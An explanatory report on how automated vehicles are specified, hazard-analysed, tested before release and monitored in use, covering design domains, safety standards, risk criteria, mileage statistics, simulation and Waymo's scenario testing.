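# Testing and monitoring AI systems in use: autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical fields

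## How an automated vehicle works and how it can malfunction

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without human supervision. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it at all times. Both kinds of system are on public roads. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the robotaxi services that Waymo and Tesla each opened in Austin, Texas, in 2025. Waymo's cars used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), while Tesla's used only cameras and at first had a safety driver in the passenger seat.

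All of these systems depend on machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing rules. Trained software can behave dangerously even when every part works as built. Testing and monitoring therefore have to look for such behaviour as well as for broken parts, in cars and in medicine, aviation and other fields where an error can kill.

### From the sensors to the brakes

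Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or almost 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian 35 metres ahead steps off the kerb. She walks at 1.4 metres per second and is 3.5 metres from the car's path, so she will enter it in 2.5 seconds. If the car holds its speed, it will cover almost 35 metres in that time and hit her.

Most designs split the driving task among modules that run one after another, starting with sensing. According to Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, cameras capture colour and texture, lidar measures depth, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather. The system usually fuses their data so that the sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. A localization module uses satellite positioning, motion sensors and often a detailed map to work out where the car is.

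Perception then turns the data into objects, representing the pedestrian as a box with a label, a position and a velocity. Prediction forecasts where she will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory that stops the car short of her, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

A delay anywhere in this chain means the car has to brake harder. If it brakes at once, a gentle deceleration of about 2.8 metres per second squared stops it within the 35 metres. If perception takes a second longer to find the pedestrian, the car needs about 4.6. With a two-second delay it needs more than 13, which is beyond what ordinary tyres can deliver.

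Mistakes also pass from one module to the next. If perception labels the pedestrian as a signpost, prediction forecasts no movement, planning keeps the speed up, and control correctly carries out a bad plan. Some information is lost even when nothing goes wrong. Kapse notes that a detector typically passes on only the box and the label, and drops the surrounding scene that might have helped a later module. The messages between modules are still readable, however, and *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) feeds them to a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system during operation and raises an alarm when a check fails. The monitor combines signals from several modules because no single module gives a complete view of the danger.

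An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 units in its hidden layer that steered using a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range finder. Training now happens on a larger scale. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers first train a network to copy human drivers, using data from large fleets, and then refine it by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins in rare and often simulated situations. Tesla moved to a single network in 2024 and dropped thousands of lines of hand-written code. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect such models to cope better with rare situations than rule-based systems do, though they describe the operational evidence as early.

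When a car with an end-to-end system misses a pedestrian, engineers find it harder to work out why. In a modular system they can pinpoint the module that went wrong, which *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats as the main advantage of that design. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) points to a partial remedy: some end-to-end models also learn side tasks such as object detection, whose outputs engineers can inspect. However, the network may not have acted on those outputs. Modular systems can also be hard to diagnose. A typical architecture in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate computer-vision components in its perception subsystem alone, and identifying the one that failed does not explain why it failed.

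### Who watches the road, and on which roads

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, and for safety the main difference between them is who must watch the road. Up to Level 2, the human driver must. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes this as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system watches the road, but a person must be available to take over when it asks. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to watch; Level 4 works only under stated conditions and Level 5 works everywhere. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Level 3 or above. The level describes the role the design gives the human, so a driver who stops paying attention is still the driver. It does not measure the system's skill. Some companies market "L2++" systems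 that can handle nearly an entire city trip, but these are still driver assistance because a human must supervise throughout.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed a system to work. It can be very narrow. In one of SAE International's examples, a truck carries parts by day along one prescribed route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, the draft UN regulation on automated driving requires a manufacturer's description of the ODD to cover geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users the system will meet.

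The edge of the domain is harder to find on the road than on paper. SAE International describes a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines. Over a short faded stretch, it can rely on a digital map or follow the car ahead, and it prompts the human to take over only when the lines stay faded for longer. The National Academies point out that a car may have to use computer vision to detect fog, and any errors in that software carry over to the check on whether the car is within its domain.

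### Four kinds of malfunction

Engineers often use "malfunction" only for faults in a component. For a learned system, a broader definition that covers unsafe behaviour from any cause is more useful.

The familiar kind of malfunction is a broken part. In one of SAE International's examples, a radar sensor fails and a Level 3 system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path, so it slows the car and prompts the human to take over. A Level 4 system with a failed computing module can switch to a spare and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot safely continue.

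A functional insufficiency is a limitation in a system's design or training that causes unsafe behaviour even though no part is broken. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) shows two street images taken in bad weather in which the object detector YOLOv4 misses the pedestrian. A car using that detector could fail to stop even if its camera worked properly and its code had no errors.

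An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the model's training data. The National Academies give the example of a novel kind of vehicle. The perception software has never been trained on an example of such a vehicle, even though the road, weather and speed may all be within the design domain.

Finally, conditions may fall outside the design domain, as when a car enters thicker fog than its engineers planned for. The system's developers have made no safety claim about that situation, and the car should usually stop or hand over control.

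These categories overlap in practice. The missed pedestrian in bad weather is a functional insufficiency if the training data included plenty of such weather, but the result of an out-of-distribution input if the data included almost none. A broken part can also produce unfamiliar inputs, such as when a faulty camera blurs the image of an ordinary street.

### Inside the design domain and outside the training

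*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) represents the situations a vehicle could meet as nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains all of them. Inside it is C, the operational design domain, and inside C is M, the part of the domain that the trained model covers. M is always an approximation of C. M also contains areas, labelled B, where the model still makes errors because of its structure or how engineers trained it.

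Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a car built for the European market:

| The sign | Region | Why the detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese sign | Outside C | The developers never meant the car to read it |
| A rare sign with few training images | Inside C, outside M | The data were too thin for the model to learn it |
| A sign the model missed although training aimed for the highest overall score | B, inside M | The training settings left a gap |

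A car that meets the rare sign is on a permitted road in permitted weather, so it would pass every check on location, speed and visibility and still misread the sign. Monitoring for departures from the design domain therefore protects only against the Chinese sign. The car may behave identically in the other two cases, but one calls for more data and the other for a change to the model or its training. At Level 5 the design domain equals W, so the developers can no longer exclude any sign.

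The fit between model and world can also worsen after release. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the data that the system meets in use. Hodge and colleagues separate three forms of it. Write *x* for an input, such as an image, and *y* for its correct label:

- In a covariate shift the inputs, p(*x*), change while the correct label for a given input, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A vision model trained on daytime images and used at night meets different contrast and brightness, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
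- In a label shift the set or mix of labels, p(*y*), changes, while examples of each existing label look as they did before. A new class of vehicle on the streets would have this effect.
- In a concept shift the inputs stay the same and the correct label changes, as would happen if a new law gave an existing sign a different meaning.

A shift in driving conditions can do harm even when it brings no new kinds of scene. The National Academies explain that statistical learning keeps its overall error low by accepting worse performance on rare cases. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of common scenes and 20% of rare ones. If rare scenes make up 1% of the total, its overall error rate is about 1.2%. In a city where those scenes make up 10% of the total, the error rate would rise to 2.9% with no change to the software.

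### Why nobody can write the full specification

Engineers write down what an ordinary component must do and test it against that document. The National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is instead its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting even this condition, which is called smoothness.

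Adding a definition in words does not solve the problem. For example, "pedestrian" may or may not include someone on a scooter or a child in a pushchair. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe it as a concept that nobody can fully specify, and the people who label training images apply their own versions of it. They cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels. The figure may not carry over to street scenes, but labelling those also relies on human judgement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specification, in which engineers set the requirements they can state and rely on monitoring during operation to cover some of the rest.

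According to the National Academies, formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can certify robustness against some narrow classes of manipulated image, but they do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. But to estimate how well a system will recognise novel inputs, engineers must assume that the unusual inputs they have gathered are representative of those still to come, and they cannot check this before the system is in use.

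### Three places to catch a malfunction

Malfunctions can be caught at three points: before release, during operation and across the fleet. The first global regulation on automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, requires checks before release and across the fleet. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data on board.

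Tests before release work best on situations that people anticipated. While the car is operating, a runtime monitor can respond to the current situation, for instance by scoring how unfamiliar an input is, and can prompt the car to slow down or stop. Hodge and colleagues also want the monitor to log violations, because these may undermine the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

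Monitoring a whole fleet can reveal faults too rare to notice in a single car. A fault that occurs once a year in each car will occur nearly three times a day in a fleet of a thousand. Finding such faults depends on someone collecting the reports. Before NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021, the timely notifications it received were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. The National Academies describe an "outer loop" that should follow a discovery, in which engineers gather data on the new situation, retrain the model and, where necessary, change how the car plans its path. They also need fresh data to verify the retrained model, because it is a new component with its own incomplete specification.

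## Setting the operating conditions, the hazards and the required level of safety

Before testing starts, a developer has to decide where the car may drive, what could go wrong there and how much risk is acceptable. The tests follow from these decisions. For example, a developer who doesn't list a closed lane as a hazard is unlikely to build a test for one.

### Writing down the design domain

Engineers, and later the car itself, must be able to check every condition in an operational design domain (ODD), so "city streets in reasonable weather" is too vague. The ISO 34503 standard sorts the conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that such standards typically use natural language, which is hard to feed into automated test tools. They turned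 the ISO 34503 list into a template that software can check. Its lane-width entry accepts only values from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, and the direction of travel has no default, so an engineer has to choose left or right.

Part of the list for a city robotaxi might look like this, with illustrative values:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | How the car checks | What it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Mapped city streets, no motorways | Position on the map | Plans a route around the road |
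| Speed | Posted limit of 50 km/h or less | Map and speed signs | Turns off before the faster road |
| Rain | Up to 7 mm per hour | Rain sensor and weather reports | Pulls over and stops |
| Roadworks | Cones or barriers mark the closure, and one lane stays open | Cameras, lidar and the city's list of works | Stops before the closure and asks for remote assistance |
| Police directing traffic | An officer gives a clear signal to stop or go | Cameras | Stops and asks for remote assistance |

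Remote assistance is advice or confirmation from a distant human while the vehicle keeps doing the driving.

This list is restrictive, so it allows only the conditions it lists, whereas a permissive list allows everything except those it lists. If flooded streets are not listed, the car may drive on them under a permissive list but not under a restrictive one. Even with a restrictive list, the car will still drive onto a flooded street unless it can detect standing water.

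The developer can keep the car off motorways by planning routes around them, but roadworks and police officers can appear on a street that was clear an hour earlier. The car therefore needs a safe response even when it cannot carry on. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists both among the things a fully automated vehicle may have to detect and respond to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for UN guidance, would let a system respond to an officer's instructions by handing control to a fallback user (a person ready to take over), but an empty robotaxi needs another strategy.

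The EU regulation also requires the system to anticipate leaving its domain and to bring the car to a minimal risk condition at the boundary. A check that is too sensitive could strand cars needlessly. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) therefore lets a car continue if a temporary positioning error only made it appear to have left its domain.

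*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes the ODD, the conditions a vehicle can handle, from the target operational domain, where it is supposed to work. Comparing the two shows how often the service will have to pause. If rain in the city exceeds 7 mm per hour on 20 days a year, the robotaxi will be off the road for part of each of those days.

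Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) argue in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that an operational design domain (ODD) does not specify what the car must be able to do inside it. They derive 21 behavioural competencies from a model of the ODD. For the robotaxi, the roadworks entry would require competencies such as merging out of a closing lane and obeying a temporary speed limit.

### From a hazard to a requirement

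A hazard is a potential source of harm. According to Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, a hazard stays latent until the car behaves dangerously in a context where someone could get hurt, and harm follows if nobody can control the resulting event. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs, how much time the car spends in such contexts, and how often someone manages to prevent the crash. Risk combines that probability with the severity of the harm.

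For the robotaxi, one entry in the hazard analysis could read:

- **Hazard:** the car enters a lane closed for roadworks.
- **Triggering condition:** wind has knocked over two cones, and the old lane lines show through the gap.
- **Consequence:** the car hits a worker at up to 50 km/h.
- **Severity:** the worker could die.
- **Exposure:** the car spends about 5% of its driving time near roadworks.
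- **Requirement:** the car must stay out of closed lanes, and must stop if it cannot find an open one.

A triggering condition is a circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour. One hazard usually has many triggering conditions, and each may need a different test.

### Rating the danger from broken parts

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, has engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Controllability reflects how easily a driver or someone else could prevent the harm, and C3 means it is hardest to prevent. A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require stricter design and testing. Adding up the three numbers gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives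 B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a failed camera sends the robotaxi into the closed lane. The event rates S3 because someone could die, E3 because the car spends 5% of its driving time near roadworks, and C3 because there is no driver to intervene. These add up to 9, which is ASIL C. In a city where the car spends more than 10% of its time near roadworks, exposure would rise to E4 and the result to ASIL D.

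The method works well when a driver is there to help. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 system, give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. No driver can hold the wheel against extreme steering torque, so that hazard needs an ASIL D safeguard, but a simple limit on the torque is enough. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain. Without a driver, safety depends much more on the perception software.

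ISO 26262 does not suit perception software, because engineers using the standard are supposed to fix every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. Any current perception system will violate this requirement if it is tested enough. The standard also takes the intended behaviour as given, so if nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, failing to slow down does not count as a malfunction.

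### Sorting scenarios into known and unknown

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely:

- **Known and safe:** the car leaves a lane closed by a full row of upright cones, and tests confirm it.
- **Known and unsafe:** the car drives through the gap left by fallen cones, and engineers have seen it do so.
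- **Unknown and unsafe:** the car also misreads a closure marked only with tape, but nobody has tried one.
- **Unknown and safe:** the car would stop for a closure marked with parked lorries, though nobody has tried that either.

Engineers deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the system or by excluding the scenario from the design domain. They have to search for unknown ones, for example with varied simulations and long drives on real roads. Nobody can list every scenario the search has missed, so the developer eventually has to argue that the remaining unsafe ones are rare enough. Skoglund and colleagues describe this as cutting off the "long tail" of increasingly improbable situations. An estimate of how rare these scenarios are in one city may not hold in another.

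### Looking for unsafe control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure to control the system adequately. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), this replaces the view of accidents as chains of component failures. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA is attractive because many accidents now come from unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly.

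For the closed lane, the analysis would go as follows:

1. Name the loss and the hazard. The loss is an injury to a road worker, and the hazard is that the car enters the closed lane.
2. Draw who or what controls the car, and with what feedback. The planner commands the steering and brakes. Perception and the map give it information, and a remote assistant can confirm a path.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. Analysts ask what happens if a command is missing, comes when it should not, comes at the wrong time or lasts too long or too short a time. Here the planner might fail to change lanes, or might move back after the last visible cone but before the works end.
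4. Work out how each unsafe action could arise. Perception may report every cone correctly while the planner treats them as separate obstacles with a usable gap. The remote assistant may then approve the path because the camera view cuts off the barrier.

No part has failed in the last example, so a search for broken parts would miss it. The example leads to new requirements, such as showing the assistant the whole closure before allowing a confirmation. Each requirement should trace back to a hazard and a loss, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains, so a reviewer can see why it exists.

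*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says STPA is mainly confined to safety-critical systems partly because it takes a lot of expert labour. STPA is also a worst-case method, so it can identify the planner's mistake without estimating how often it will happen. End-to-end driving systems pose another problem, because if one network does everything, the analyst has fewer internal commands to examine. *UniSTPA* (2025) found that existing studies mostly analysed individual modules of conventional systems.

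### Requirements for perception and for the monitor

The requirement to stay out of closed lanes applies to the whole car. Next, according to Hodge and colleagues, engineers work out how each learned component could contribute to the hazard, then set requirements for that component.

When braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 32 metres to stop, and it travels another 14 metres during one second of processing. The perception system should therefore report the closure from at least 46 metres away, or 50 with a small margin.

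A runtime monitor can act later because the car can brake harder. The EU regulation sets a target of no more than 4 metres per second squared for braking in a minimal risk manoeuvre. At that rate the car needs 24 metres to stop, plus 7 metres for a half-second delay, so the monitor's deadline could be 35 metres. The car takes about 1.1 seconds to travel between the two deadlines.

Now suppose the developer will accept one entry into a closed lane per 100,000 closures. One way to share out that allowance is:

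- **Perception requirement:** at 50 km/h, report a closed lane at least 50 metres before it begins, and miss that deadline at no more than 1 in 1,000 closures.
- **Monitor requirement:** raise an alarm at least 35 metres before the closure if the planned path enters it, in at least 99% of the cases that perception has missed.

The last clause is essential because a monitor might detect 99% of all closures but far fewer of the ones that perception misses, especially if both use the same camera. If it catches only half of those, the car will enter one closed lane per 2,000 closures, 50 times the allowed rate. The monitor also needs a limit on its false alarm rate, or it could stop the car for every stray cone.

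Werling and colleagues show that splitting up a requirement can reduce the amount of testing needed, provided the parts fail independently. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. But if heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true figure is about ten times higher. Engineers therefore have to test for shared causes of failure as well as for each sensor's own error rate.

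### How safe is safe enough?

The allowance of one entry per 100,000 closures should follow from a decision about overall risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates that risk by multiplying each scenario's exposure, crash probability and consequences, and adding the results over the whole design domain. At the allowed rate, a fleet that passes 200,000 closures a year will enter two closed lanes a year. If a worker is in the way one time in 20, the fleet will hit someone about once every ten years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the criterion used.

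**No unreasonable risk** is the usual wording in regulations. It permits some crashes, as any workable rule must. Nolte and colleagues criticise a German regulation under which authorities must revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, that would ban automated cars. "Unreasonable" still has to be defined. The EU regulation defines it as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations, and leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptance criteria. Sidley notes that the draft UN regulation has no quantitative performance requirements. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that similar definitions in an industry white paper seem to give developers "an outsized vote" on what is acceptable.

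BMW's target for its Level 3 system was a **positive risk balance**, meaning that it should be better than the average driver. This criterion permits new kinds of crash as long as total harm falls. Its appeal is that a system can save lives well before it is perfect. But the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could pass while driving worse than a sober, attentive person. The criterion also gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once the car passes. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes the ALARP rule, which does require further reduction, until risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

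**As good as a competent and careful driver** is a higher standard, used in both the UN rules and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It still permits crashes that such a driver could not have avoided. Nobody keeps crash statistics for competent and careful drivers as a group, so developers have to model such a driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the model driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds stops in 24 metres, but one with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs 35 metres and hits the pedestrian. Under the second assumption, the same crash by an automated car would count as unavoidable. Under proposed UN guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed to be better.

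Requiring that **no group of road users is made worse off** addresses a gap in any criterion based on total harm, which can be met even when one group suffers more injuries. For example, if human drivers in a city seriously injure 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would injure 30 occupants and 45 pedestrians, total injuries would fall by a quarter but injuries to pedestrians would rise by half. A positive risk balance allows this, as does the "overall level of risk" in the EU definition, although the EU regulation separately forbids putting the lives of people outside the car below those inside. Koopman and Widen argue more generally that safety should cover more than net harm.

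A strict version of this rule could block a system that prevents many deaths but slightly increases the risk to one group. It is also hard to prove that a system meets the rule. If wheelchair users account for 1% of road deaths, showing that their risk has not risen takes roughly 100 times as much driving as showing the same for road users as a whole. A developer can more realistically set separate targets for a few large groups, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and directly test the hazards that mainly affect smaller groups.

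## Testing before release

Once a developer has set its requirements, it has to show that the car meets them. Fatal crashes are too rare for the developer to do this before release by driving the car and counting crashes.

### Why driving alone cannot prove safety

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. Its true death rate could still be well above zero, and a short calculation gives the upper limit:

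1. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *r* this is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ.
2. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3. The limit is therefore about 3/*n*.

A fleet that drives 100 million miles without a death could therefore still have a true rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the US average.

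*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used this reasoning to work out how far a fleet of automated cars would have to drive. The report's figure for the US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

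The figure has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates the 2025 fatality rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. The latest official rate, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), is an estimated 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives 294 million miles. Rates tend to be lower in the first half of the year, so the full-year figure is a fairer benchmark.

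These figures are minimums, because a single death would raise the 272 million miles to about 430 million. A fleet that passes has also shown only that it is no worse than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles for its death rate to be estimated to within 20%, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

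Injuries are easier to test for because they are more common than deaths. At the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's data, the same formula gives just under 4 million injury-free miles, which the hundred cars would drive in about two months. But a low injury rate doesn't rule out a rare fatal fault.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles add up (Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's 2025 mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death on its old software and 2 million on a new version. If all the miles count, the upper limit is about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. If only the miles on the new version count, it is 150. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, but the mileage can't show where. The developer needs separate evidence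 that the update didn't make the car more dangerous, which is hard to get for a retrained end-to-end network because its behaviour may have changed on any road.

### From single components to public roads

Developers therefore combine several kinds of test, and usually start with those that are cheap and can't hurt anyone.

Component tests check one part at a time. For example, the robotaxi's perception system is allowed to miss its 50-metre deadline at no more than 1 in 1,000 lane closures. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need 3,000 closures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. The closures must be different, because a hundred frames of the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one.

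Engineers can also replay sensor data from real drives through new software, which quickly shows whether the new version still detects what the old one did. However, the recording doesn't change in response to what the new software does. If the original car slowed for a cyclist and the new software would have kept going, the cyclist in the recording still passes safely. Engineers call this kind of replay open-loop testing, as opposed to closed-loop testing, where the car's actions affect what happens next.

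Open-loop scores can be misleading. A common one, average displacement error, measures how far a planned path strays from the recorded one. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between this error and planners' performance in closed-loop simulation. One likely reason is that a planner can copy a human's path closely but be unable to recover after drifting half a metre off it.

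Simulators make closed-loop testing possible without risk. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, distinguish four set-ups:

- **Model-in-the-loop:** both the driving logic and its surroundings are computer models.
- **Software-in-the-loop:** the actual driving software runs in a simulated world.
- **Hardware-in-the-loop:** physical hardware, such as the car's computer, receives simulated inputs.
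- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a real car drives among virtual traffic or other virtual surroundings.

These labels alone don't show which parts of a test are real. A vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, may use real brakes but feed the perception software artificial images. Such a test provides good evidence about stopping distance but weaker evidence about detection.

Simulation also lets engineers introduce faults on purpose to check that their tests would catch them. In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues altered Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, so that it doubled every speed limit. Their checking software logged 227 violations in 120 seconds, compared with none in 135 seconds for the unaltered system. The software checked the rules at every time step, so one incident can count as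 many violations, as a single collision did in another of their tests.

Closed-track tests use real sensors, tyres and brakes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's staff stage near-collisions on a track. They first rehearse with only one participant moving at a time, then mark the latest point at which the car can brake and a line that no other participant may cross. They use mannequins instead of people when a scene is too dangerous. Some scenes can't be staged because they are too fast or need something the track lacks, such as a light-rail line.

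Road tests with a safety driver expose the car to situations that nobody thought to stage. The developer may then release a few cars without a driver, in a small area and under limited conditions. Waymo's first driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix kept to roads with speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. Without a safety driver, nobody in the car can correct a mistake, so earlier tests should already have found the common ones.

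### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario is a description of a traffic situation with adjustable values. Engineers usually define it at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a gap of 10 to 40 metres between the car and the pedestrian. A concrete scenario fixes every value so that engineers can run and repeat it.

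The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with each added parameter. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, and a seventh makes it ten million. Waymo deals with this by choosing representative cases and dropping parameters that shouldn't matter. For example, when a vehicle pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes or five.

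Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests represent, and it is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of those situations. Developers can check their scenarios against the operational design domain and crash records, and can look at what is different about a new city. In test drives before it began driverless service in San Francisco, Waymo found that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common there as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. It added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

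Road testing then gave a rough measure of what the scenario library was missing. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 conflicts started by another road user in which a safety driver took over and a simulation predicted a collision without the takeover. The library had no match for 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the gaps left by a careful analysis are a good reason to keep collecting new ones.

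Engineers can use each result to choose the next test instead of fixing all the tests beforehand. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time when the pedestrian appears 40 metres ahead, but hits her when she appears at 10 metres. The engineers next try the midpoint, 25 metres, and the car stops. At 17.5 metres it hits her, and at 21.25 it stops. After five runs, they know that the shortest distance at which the car stops in time is between 17.5 and 21.25 metres. An evenly spaced grid would need nine runs for the same precision, and the saving is usually much larger with several parameters.

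Searches are good at finding failures, but they don't show how often those failures would happen on the road. They also produce a different set of tests for each software version, which makes versions hard to compare. Waymo therefore uses a fixed library of tests to compare releases and looks for new problems with other methods.

### Estimating how often rare crashes happen

Importance sampling can estimate the crash rate from deliberately difficult tests. Engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then give each result less weight to compensate.

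Suppose that when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, she is less than 15 metres from the car in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The car hits her in 20% of these close encounters and never in the others, so the true crash rate is 2 per 10,000 encounters.

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Close encounters among them | About 10 | About 5,000 |
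| Crashes | About 2 | About 1,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Estimated crashes per 10,000 | 2 | 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 |
| Typical error | About 70% | About 3% |

The weight is the real frequency of close encounters divided by their frequency in the test. Ordinary sampling would need more than 5 million runs to be as precise.

The method has two weak points. First, if close encounters are twice as common as the engineers believe, the true crash rate is also twice their estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. Second, the method assumes that the car never crashes in the remaining, easier encounters. Those made up 5,000 of the runs, and by the 3/*n* rule, 5,000 runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate as high as 6 per 10,000, three times the estimate. Engineers therefore need either many more runs of these encounters or a good physical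 argument that the car can always stop in them.

Waymo's scenario library does not use such weights, so its results can't be converted into a crash rate. They show whether the car handles dangerous situations at least as well as a good human driver would.

### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

The human driver in Waymo's comparison is a computer model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a driver who is always sober and always looking at the danger, which no real driver is. Its response time is based on data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and is shorter when a danger becomes clear quickly. The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts only the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose one without knowing the result.

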